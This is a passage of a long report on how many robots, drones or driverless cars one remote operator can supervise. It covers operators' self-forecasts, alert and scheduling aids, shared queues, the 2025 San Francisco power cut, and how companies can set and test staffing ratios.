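| Finley and colleagues | None | Forecast of a score | 8 to 21 points too low | None between people |
| Sanbonmatsu and colleagues | None | Rank among other people | About 13 points too high | Very weak between people |
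| Konishi and colleagues | None | Estimate after each stretch | Too low for 15 of 17 people with three tasks | Worse with three tasks than with one |

Operators can underestimate their own score and still overestimate their rank. For example, an operator who catches 70 per cent of problems when most colleagues catch 80 might forecast 65 per cent and still claim to be better than average. Ranking oneself requires knowing how others perform, and an operator alone at a console sees little of that.

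The wording of the questions may also affect what people think about when they answer. The people who forecast their tracking scores knew they were predicting the effect of a second task, so they had a reason to consider what could go wrong. The Utah students judged their ability in general and could think of times when they had coped well.

Feedback gives people a starting point for a forecast, but it may not cover the conditions they need to predict. The tracking participants learned their score on one task before forecasting, but still had to guess how much to subtract for a second task. An operator who knows their results with two robots would face the same difficulty in forecasting results with three. The novices in the tunnel study had even less information, since they never saw what happened to the robot.

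Practice can lead people to forecast their performance too low or too high. Someone who is still improving may do better than they forecast, as the tracking participants perhaps did, but practising only on quiet streets may lead an operator to forecast too high for busy ones.

Timing probably matters too, since people can expect their performance to drop and then fail to notice when it does. Bratzke and Bryce cite studies in which drivers using phones were often unaware of how much their driving suffered. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people doing three tasks at once underrated themselves afterwards. *Attention in our digital ecosystem*, a review of research on using several media at once, also describes large differences between studies, including some in which people accurately judged the drop in their performance. None of the experiments in the table varied the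 wording, feedback, practice and timing separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### The missing test with several robots

No one in these experiments supervised several robots at once. In a direct test, operators would predict what share of problems they would catch with, say, two, four and six robots, and researchers would then measure the share they caught with each number of robots. Participants in the RoboLeader experiments did have several robots, but they rated their general ability to control their attention rather than predicting their performance.

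People left robots behind in Crandall and Cummings's maze, which suggests some overconfidence about time, but the researchers did not collect forecasts that could be scored.

Without a direct test, a manager does not know whether to adjust an operator's estimate of their own limit up or down. Subtracting one robot from every estimate assumes that operators are overconfident by about one robot. If they are as cautious as the people in the tracking experiment, the company will employ more operators than it needs. An operator who says "five" but can manage only three will still have one robot too many.

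## Raising the number with alerts, scheduling and shared operators

A company whose operators can manage only three robots may still need them to manage five. Four kinds of aid could help, though each also adds a new way to fail. Alerts shorten the time before an operator notices a problem, and scheduling software chooses which robot to help next. A shared queue sends each request to whichever operator is free, and a single map of the fleet means the operator doesn't have to piece together separate feeds.

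### Warnings when a robot goes off course

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone trials, most of the waiting came from problems nobody had noticed, so alerts address a large part of the delay. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts at Aalborg University in Denmark with 22 people, mostly students. The analysis covers 21 of them because one chose to watch without intervening.

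Participants watched simulated robots sweep back and forth across a map. Every five seconds, the software picked a robot and made it veer 15 degrees off its path. Unless the participant redirected it, the robot either returned to its path on its own after six seconds or stopped until someone rescued it. Each person completed four sessions of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots, and with or without warnings, which appeared as an orange icon in a list beside the map.

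Without warnings, participants took about 1.2 seconds longer to correct a stray robot when they had six robots than when they had three. With warnings, the difference was only 0.2 seconds, which could be chance. Warnings also reduced breakdowns with six robots by an average of 1.5 per session. They therefore removed most of the disadvantage of having more places to look. But the software produced problems at the same rate for six robots as for three. A real fleet of six would probably produce about twice as many, and warnings would not make the extra problems quicker to fix.

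The researchers did not track participants' eyes, but in interviews more than half said that when they had warnings, they watched the list and used the map only to steer robots back. One described dealing with a warning and then finding that another robot had gone astray. Watching only the list worked because every deviation triggered a warning. If the software missed some problems, operators who watched only the list would miss them too. They would also still be supervising the larger number of robots, such as six, that they had been given because the warnings worked.

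### False alarms and misses

Designers of an alert have to decide how sensitive to make it. Suppose software checks a fleet 1,000 times, and a robot needs help in ten of those checks. A sensitive setting might catch nine of the ten, but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of the other 990 checks. That gives 99 false alarms, so only one alert in 12 is real. A stricter setting might catch seven of the ten and raise about ten false alarms. About two alerts in five would then be real, but the operator would get no alert in three of the ten checks where a robot needed help.

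According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, designers usually make alerts sensitive because they assume a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. But frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the alerts, and the problem is worse when real hazards are rare.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory studied both false alarms and misses with RoboLeader. Chen, Barnes and Qu describe it as a software agent that coordinates a team of ground robots and revises their routes. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had each operator manage four simulated robots with RoboLeader's help while also looking for targets, answering messages and watching gauges. RoboLeader was 60 or 90 per cent reliable, and its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

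The type of alert error, false alarms or misses, affected the tasks that required visual scanning: finding targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation. This may be because false alarms lead operators to check robots that are fine, while misses force them to check everything themselves.

Neither false alarms nor misses are always worse. In a simulated baggage-screening task, *No Tendency for Human Operators to Agree with Automation* found no general difference in how they affected accuracy or response time. But a false alarm may be worse for a robot operator, because it draws their attention away from the other robots.

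Chen and colleagues also had participants rate their own ability to control their attention. These ratings were more closely related to performance on the messages and gauges than on the targets and routes. Self-judgement may therefore be most informative about how well operators do work they treat as secondary, which in a robot fleet could include watching feeds where nothing seems to be happening.

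*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), a later RoboLeader experiment, varied how much responsibility the agent had for a convoy's route. Overall, more automation improved performance and reduced workload, but people who rated their control of attention low did not benefit, unlike those who rated it high. People with strong spatial ability did worse at the highest level of automation. The same aid may therefore justify an extra robot for one operator but not for another.

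### Software that chooses the next robot

An operator who sees three warnings at once still has to decide which robot to help first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues built software to make that choice in the game from the earlier trials, where robots collected objects from a maze (*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, 2011).

The researchers used recordings of people managing eight robots to estimate how long operators took to choose a robot, and what happened while they helped it and while they left it alone. They could then use a simulation to estimate what the score would have been if operators had chosen differently.

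The software sorted robots into five states, such as needing a destination or having reached an object. A schedule ranked those states by priority for each of the game's eight minutes. Robots making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible orders for each minute and about 110 billion possible schedules. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The chosen schedule gave low priority to sending robots into the maze in the last three minutes, when people had tended to send too many. In the simulation, it raised the score by nearly three points.

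Twelve people then played with eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or clicked "Next" and got the robot the software had selected. Average scores were lowest with automatic selection, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The simulation did not allow for automatic selection changing how long people spent on each robot. People actually took 1.6 seconds longer than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they sometimes had to work out what was happening to a robot they had not picked. In the earlier delivery example, an extra 1.6 seconds per interaction would lower fan-out from 7 to 6.4. The Carnegie Mellon simulations, in which scheduling helped so much, left out this extra time.

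Small equipment changes could also make the predictions wrong. A computer upgrade between the two experiments made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15. That alone made the original forecast wrong. A schedule tuned to one control room might need recalculating after a minor software update.

Eight of the 12 participants liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked automatic selection least. Several said the highlights drew their attention to robots they might have missed. Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide operators and not dictate to them. The results give good reason not to dictate, but the case for guiding is based on participants' preferences, because highlighting did not significantly improve scores either.

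### One queue for several operators

With fixed assignments, one operator can be idle while robots wait for another. A shared queue prevents this. Suppose two operators look after eight robots like those in the earlier queue example, which on average run for 90 seconds and then need 15 seconds of help. The operators can take four robots each, or both can answer requests from all eight.

The table also shows a case with uneven demand, in which four robots at busy crossings run for an average of 45 seconds and four on quiet paths run for 180. The other assumptions are unchanged.

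| Demand | Average wait with four robots each | Average wait with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 8.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Uneven | 12.4 s | 3.9 s |

When two operators each supervise a fixed set of robots and demand is uneven, the one with the busier robots works 79 per cent of the time and the other works 30 per cent. If they share a queue, the less busy operator can take some of the other's requests.

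But an operator from the pool may know less about the robot. If this adds three seconds to each interaction, the average time from request to recovery when demand is even is 23.7 seconds, compared with 23.1 with fixed assignments. When demand is uneven, the shared queue is still faster, at 24.3 seconds compared with 27.4. Pooling therefore suits short requests that need little background, especially when busy periods move between districts. The calculation applies only to alert response. If a fleet also needs continuous monitoring, someone still has to be responsible for each feed.

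### Two people with the same robots

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, tested how much a second operator adds. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 in pairs, searching for simulated explosives for 20 minutes. They had either six robots that searched buildings for bombs, or those six plus eight more that cleared mines outdoors. Partners could see the results of each other's commands and exchange messages.

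With 14 robots, people working alone found an average of 28 mines, while pairs found 30.5 between them. The second operator added little, partly because the easiest mines were clustered around the building entrances and the rest took longer to find. With six robots, pairs found 7.1 bombs and people working alone found 5. Output per person was lower in the pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

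The pairs did have more attention to spare. With 14 robots, each partner answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone did. For a fleet where emergencies are rare but serious, that spare attention might matter more than finding a few extra mines.

Many pairs divided the work by type of robot. Pairs whose partners differed more in how many mine-clearing robots they used also found more mines (a correlation of 0.89). Whetten and colleagues see this as a benefit of specialising. But a pair that used few of these robots would have found few mines and could not have had a large difference between partners, so some of the correlation could appear even if specialising did not help.

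Sharing robots also creates a risk of conflicting commands. In this experiment, the robot followed the latest one. Partners can avoid conflicts by talking, but Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) found in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* that this takes time. In their study, eight pairs operated a drone and a ground robot in a simulated nuclear plant, with one robot per person.

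| Arrangement | Mission time | Collisions | Delay in handing over work | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 293 s | 0.9 | 6.6 s | 158 |
| Separate places, shared display | 352 s | 3.0 | 11.8 s | 250 |
| Same room, individual displays | 385 s | 3.3 | 17.3 s | 299 |

These operators had to coordinate continually, unlike staff who answer separate requests from a queue. But when robots work together, a company could lose much of the benefit of a second operator if the two cannot see the same display or are in different places.

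### An assistant for four aircraft

Software can also take over some of a second operator's monitoring. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a software assistant at NASA with ten certified drone pilots. Each pilot supervised four small simulated aircraft that were mapping a wildfire. In some scenarios one aircraft's battery drained unusually fast, and in the others worsening weather reduced visibility for all four.

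The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent messages when the score changed. Once it reached 50, the assistant recommended an action, such as sending an aircraft back to base. The pilot could ask for the reason, change the action or ignore it.

Without the assistant, two of the ten pilots acted on the battery problem and five acted on the weather. With it, all ten acted on both. Among pilots who responded to the weather, the average response time was 34 seconds with the assistant and 67 without. Eight pilots acted on the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none acted on it only when they lacked the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. Dulchinos and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference in objective performance.

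The researchers had scripted the assistant's messages in advance, and its advice suited each problem. Nine pilots followed the recommendation in both scenarios, while the tenth acted before receiving one. Half the pilots carried out an action without previewing it, which saved time here but could spread a mistake to all four aircraft if the assistant were wrong.

### One map instead of separate feeds

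FleetScape, the drone system, gives the operator a three-dimensional miniature of the site, seen through a headset. The miniature shows each drone's position, its planned route and the surfaces it has inspected. A list gives every drone's status, and the operator can select one drone to open its camera view.

Six experienced pilots tested *FleetScape*, each completing seven-minute building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. Each inspection was paused three times, with the display hidden, while the pilot answered questions about the drones and the mission. Pilots also rated their own awareness and workload after each inspection.

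| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status, measured (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, measured (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness, self-rated | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload, self-rated (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, pilots still understood the overall mission fairly well but lost track of individual drones. Nearly all of that decline came between 5 and 10 drones. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness fell almost as much from 10 to 15 drones as from 5 to 10, even though measured awareness hardly changed from 10 to 15. The pilots correctly sensed that larger fleets were harder to follow, but a manager could not have told from their ratings where awareness dropped most. The exact pattern is uncertain because there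 were only six pilots.

Output per drone may have fallen simply because work was running short, since 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points.

The researchers put the practical range at 5 to 10 drones. They did not test the same pilots with separate feeds, so the study cannot show that the miniature raised the number. The single view also caused some problems. In crowded areas, pilots had trouble selecting moving drones and had to go back to the status list. An early version zoomed in on any drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose sight of the wider mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler.

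### Whether aids raise confidence faster than performance

An aid that makes the work feel easier could lead operators to accept more robots than they can handle. None of these robot experiments compared operators' forecasts with their performance, with or without the aid. In the experiment with coding agents, the limit people named rose more with an aid than the number of agents they ran.

Two of the robot studies suggest a similar risk. Automatic selection in the maze lowered people's workload ratings without raising their scores. In Whetten and Goodrich's experiment, 75 per cent of people working alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69 per cent of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better. Yet the pairs found only slightly more mines than people working alone. If asked, the pairs would probably have been more willing to take on more robots, although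 their spare attention might have justified some of that confidence.

With NASA's pilots, by contrast, the assistant greatly increased the number who dealt with the battery problem but barely changed their average ratings of workload, awareness and trust. Without the assistant, most pilots missed the failing battery, but the group still agreed on average afterward that the station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.7 with the assistant).

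Similarly, two thirds of the Aalborg participants said that none of the sessions had been unmanageable, although more robots broke down when they supervised six without warnings. Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six than when there were three. This may be because each robot went astray about half as often, and because when participants were slow to react, they saw more robots recover by themselves. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18 per cent of stray robots recovered by themselves, compared with zero in the other sessions. One participant said that seeing robots return to their paths before they could step in had made them trust the robots more.

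## Setting and testing a ratio for a working fleet

Companies already have to choose a ratio of robots to operators, although nobody has tested how well operators predict how many robots they can supervise. Companies that publish their ratios seldom say how often a robot needs help or whether anyone watches it in between, so a company has to run its own test to learn how often its robots would wait too long for help.

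### Ratios in current use

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven makers of driverless vehicles how often their remote staff help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's March report, and no federal standards govern the work. Waymo's letter has more figures than most, but the company treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

Waymo does disclose the figures behind the ratio mentioned earlier, about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. That is 43 cars per agent on duty, though one agent does not watch 43 feeds. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 employees working 40 hours a week, or roughly one for every ten cars. Fewer than 70 people are free to answer a particular request, because the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, and agents may answer only the kinds of request they have passed a test for.

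How busy these agents are depends on how often the cars request help, which the companies keep secret. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 trips for every hour an agent is on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds and cars send one per trip, an agent is busy for 17 minutes of the hour. If they send three per trip, the agent is busy for 51 minutes, although the ratio of cars to agents is still 43.

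Waymo argues that the number of requests doesn't indicate how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. But the number matters for staffing, so Waymo tracks it by city and time of day.

Figures for delivery robots need similar care. Rojas describes remote staff watching 20 or more robots and waiting for one to stall. In Seoul, Woowa Brothers, the company behind the food delivery platform Baemin, said that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, compared with two or three when the service began in February 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). But its operators no longer watch every robot continuously. Software gives them a task when a robot needs help. The two Seoul ratios therefore measure different things, because the operators' job changed.

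The whole Seoul fleet also has "more than 20" robots, so one person may be covering all of them. The figure is no evidence that the same person could manage 40.

Baemin's robots cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention. This figure leaves out time spent waiting for an operator, because a waiting robot covers no distance. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. Eight times two or three robots is 16 to 24, which suggests that each operator handles about as many interventions as before. But that is true only if each robot makes as many deliveries per hour as it used to, and the robots have become much busier. Monthly distance per robot has grown from 14 kilometres (56 across four robots) to about 350 (more than 7,000 across just over 20). A company comparing itself with Baemin would need the number of interventions per robot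 per hour.

Section 107.35 of the US federal aviation rules forbids a person to pilot more than one small drone at a time, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the limit for operators who show that they can fly safely. Drone light shows rely on these waivers.

The FAA's new Part 108 rules would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight without case-by-case waivers (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so it does not yet set any numerical limit. The 2025 proposal includes a provision on limits for flight coordinators (Autonomy Global, 2025, *White Paper Part 108 NPRM*), but the final version may differ.

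According to Human Progress, which is not an official source, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars and have since loosened the rule.

### The San Francisco power cut

A ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when many robots need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

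According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told a city hearing that the cars had performed well early in the power cut but had difficulties as it continued into the evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stood still for two minutes or longer. That would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count some cars more than once. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 stalled cars.

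A San Francisco emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called it 31 times in all, the city's head of emergency management says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributed both the slow hotline and the slow answers to its cars to the surge in requests. A California law now requires companies to staff a line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Companies therefore have to include these calls when they work out how many operators they need.

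Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped and requested help, as designed, but the company had too few people ready to answer.

Suppose three operators serve 100 robots, and each robot sends one request an hour that takes a minute to answer. The operators are normally busy 56 per cent of the time. If a power cut then stops 60 robots at once, each operator has 20 to help, and the last ones wait 19 minutes. Six operators would cut that wait to 9 minutes, and 30 would cut it to one minute. But if the software could restart 40 of the 60 robots without an operator's help, the original three operators would reach the last robot in 6 minutes.

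Waymo says it now gives its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager could not say how many people the company had added.

More operators would not solve everything. Bryant Walker Smith points out in a commentary for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. An operator who takes requests in order of arrival could waste minutes on a car that cannot move until another one does. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and operators cannot help a car without a connection to it.

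### Choosing the longest acceptable delay

Before testing begins, the person responsible for safety should decide how long a robot may go without help and what share of problems may exceed that limit. A delivery company might allow three minutes on a wide pavement but only 30 seconds in a road, and accept that 5 per cent of problems will take longer. The clock should start when the robot gets into trouble, because starting it when the software sends an alert or the operator opens the feed leaves out the time before anyone noticed.

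The limit also depends on what a robot does when nobody answers. Interiano, writing for Aurora, says its trucks should remain safe even then, for example by pulling off the freeway. A delivery robot that can only stop is less safe if it stops in the middle of a crossing. A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can also cause harm when hundreds use it at once, as San Francisco found, so the company should also decide how many robots may be stopped in one district at the same time.

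### Timing real interventions

The next step is to measure how long interventions take and how often robots need them. For each intervention, the company should record when the problem began, when the alert arrived, when the operator opened the feed, when they sent a command and when they left the recovered robot. Software can log everything except the start of the problem, which someone usually has to find on the video. The company also needs to review a sample of recordings in which nobody intervened, because they may show problems that both the software and the operator missed.

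The company should look separately at the slowest interventions and the busiest hours, not only at averages. A few very long interventions contribute the most to other robots' waiting time, and requests that average 10 an hour over a day may reach 30 an hour at dinner time.

It also has to repeat the measurements when the robots improve. Motional, another of the companies that replied to Markey, says about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6 per cent because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Timings from 2022 would mostly come from work that Motional's staff now seldom do.

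When better software reduces the number of interventions, those that remain may well be the hard ones. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests for help a day, of which 90 take 10 seconds each and ten take a minute each, for a total of 1,500 seconds. New software then removes 80 of the easy requests. The fleet now sends a fifth as many requests, but they still take 700 seconds, nearly half the original time. A manager who responded by giving each operator five times as many robots would more than double the operators' work.

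### Calculating a starting ratio

The fan-out formula uses these times to give a rough upper limit on the number of robots, and a queue calculation then uses them to give the waits. The share of requests that wait too long needs checking, because it can be high even when the average wait is short. In the earlier queue example, the average wait with four robots is about 8 seconds, but about 9 per cent of requests wait longer than 30 seconds. The share is 5 per cent with three robots and 2 per cent with two. A company that accepts 5 per cent should start with no more than three.

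If operators have to find problems by watching the feeds, robots will wait longer than this. The company should then start with fewer robots, two in this example, and use the trials to find out whether three is safe.

### Collecting forecasts and planting failures

Each operator should then forecast their own results in writing. The question has to describe the task fully: "You will supervise three robots for two hours in evening traffic. Out of every 20 problems, how many will you deal with within 30 seconds?" Operators should also answer it for one more robot than they will supervise in the trial. The answers should not affect anyone's pay or shifts, because operators will give high forecasts if managers reward them.

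In the trial, operators work at their normal console while the company introduces failures without warning them. Recorded video can test whether they notice a problem, but testing the whole intervention requires a simulation, because a recording cannot respond to commands. Nobody should create real failures on public streets. Some companies already have suitable material. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, turns interactions that its staff could have handled better into training simulations, and Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events.

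Some of the planted failures should trigger no alert. Two should happen at once on different robots, because an operator who handles either failure well on its own may focus on the first and miss the second. At least one session should reproduce the power cut, with a whole group of robots requesting help for the same reason. Other sessions should be almost empty, with perhaps one failure in an hour or two, because boredom causes a different kind of miss.

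The length of the trial also matters. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes they work. A trial covering only the first half hour of a shift would be weak evidence of how either company's staff perform in the last hour, especially Aurora's.

If operators rely on alerts, the company has to test the alert software as well as the operators. Suppose the software misses 3 per cent of problems, and operators respond too late to 5 per cent of those it reports. Almost 8 per cent of problems then do not get help in time. A trial that planted only problems that trigger alerts would give a figure of 5 per cent.

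### How many failures to plant

A perfect score is convincing only if the trial is long enough. If an operator misses a share *p* of failures, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An operator who misses 5 per cent has about a 4.6 per cent chance of catching 60 in a row. A company that sees 60 catches and no misses can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent.

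The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failures:

highest plausible miss rate after no misses ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an operator catches every failure in a test, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 15 per cent with 20 failures, 5 per cent with 60 and 1 per cent with 300. An operator with a perfect score on the shortest test could still miss one problem in seven. A failure also counts as missed if the operator deals with it too late.

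The trial can continue after a miss if the company has planned for it. The table gives the exact number of failures to plant for each number of misses the company allows.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed to support 5% | Failures needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose a row in advance. Suppose it plants 59 failures, sees one miss and only then decides to continue to 93. An operator who misses 5 per cent of failures would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

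A test that allows no misses needs the fewest robot failures, but it fails many good operators. An operator who misses only 2 per cent of failures has a 30 per cent chance of catching all 60 in a test. If the test uses 124 failures and allows two misses, that operator's chance of passing rises to 55 per cent.

Pooled results from several operators support a claim about the crew's average performance, not each operator's. Suppose ten operators face six failures each and catch all 60. An operator who misses a fifth of all failures would still catch six in a row about one time in four, so the company could have such an operator on the crew without knowing it. Pooling easy and hard conditions causes a similar problem. If 50 of the 60 failures occurred singly and ten occurred in pairs, catching all ten supports only the claim that the miss rate for simultaneous failures is below 26 per cent.

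Quiet periods take the longest to test. At one failure an hour, 60 failures take 60 hours. The company could plant failures more often, but operators would then expect them and stay alert, so the test would no longer show how they perform when little happens. It is probably better to spread the quiet hours across the crew, accept that the results give only a crew average, and add evidence from recordings of real shifts.

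Even a good result, such as a miss rate of 1 per cent, means that in a fleet with 100 problems a day, one robot a day gets no help in time. That rate also applies only to failures like the ones in the trial. A trial that planted 300 stalled robots, for example, would not show what happens in a citywide power cut.

### What an operator's confidence may decide

After the trial, the company can compare each operator's forecast with the result. An operator who forecasts 57 catches out of 60 and makes 45 needs to see video of the 15 failures they missed, because they may not know that most of them happened. An operator who forecasts 45 and makes 57 could be too modest, or could have needed more effort than they can keep up for a shift. A supervisor should ask which before offering them another robot. In both cases, the company can use the gap to look for a training need. If a whole crew takes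 the trial, the company can also calculate the bias and discrimination of their forecasts at that ratio.

Operators should also be free to refuse another robot, or hand one back, without having to prove they are overloaded. Several companies already let staff reduce their own load. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the software immediately stops sending them requests. May Mobility takes people off active work if they report being too tired to continue. It also asks them before every shift whether they are well rested and ready to work, and a manager makes a separate assessment of each person.

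An operator's refusal to take another robot can lower the ratio straight away, but an offer to take more should lead to another trial. If an operator refuses a fourth robot they could have handled, the company pays for some extra labour, whereas someone at a crossing may be hurt if the operator accepts one they cannot handle.

Even an honest forecast from an operator cannot replace the trial, because people's forecasts in the laboratory studies were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and there is no standard correction.

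### Raising and lowering the ratio

If the crew passes, the company can raise the ratio one robot at a time, repeating the trial after each change. Live work should stay at the last ratio that passed. After each increase, the company should spend a few weeks checking real waits and reviewing recordings before it tries the next. It should also remeasure how long operators leave each robot alone, since that changes with the size of the team.

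It is best not to change the robots, the duty and the ratio all at once. Rojas reports that new software from Serve Robotics, a US delivery company, cut supervisors' interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed by more than half in difficult, crowded places. A faster robot travels farther before anyone notices that something is wrong, so the old limit on delay may no longer be safe, even though a third fewer interventions per robot would seem to justify giving each operator 50% more robots. A switch from continuous monitoring to alert response, like Baemin's, calls for a completely new set of trials.

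Some events should lower the ratio without a meeting. A company might set these triggers:

- More than 5 per cent of the past hour's problems exceeded the acceptable delay.
- Three robots are waiting for the same operator.
- Five robots in one district have asked for help for the same reason within ten minutes.
- The robots have new software, or have started work in an area the trials did not cover.
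- An operator asks for fewer robots.

The numbers are examples, and each company would have to adjust them to its own delays. The trigger for requests with a common cause is the one that might have helped in San Francisco, because the early requests would have revealed the pattern before the backlog formed.

Lowering the ratio during a shift requires either more operators or fewer robots. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A company without spare staff has only the last option, and it has to act while the robots can still park themselves. During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. If robots need an operator's help to park, a company that waits until its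 operators are overloaded will have nobody free to help.
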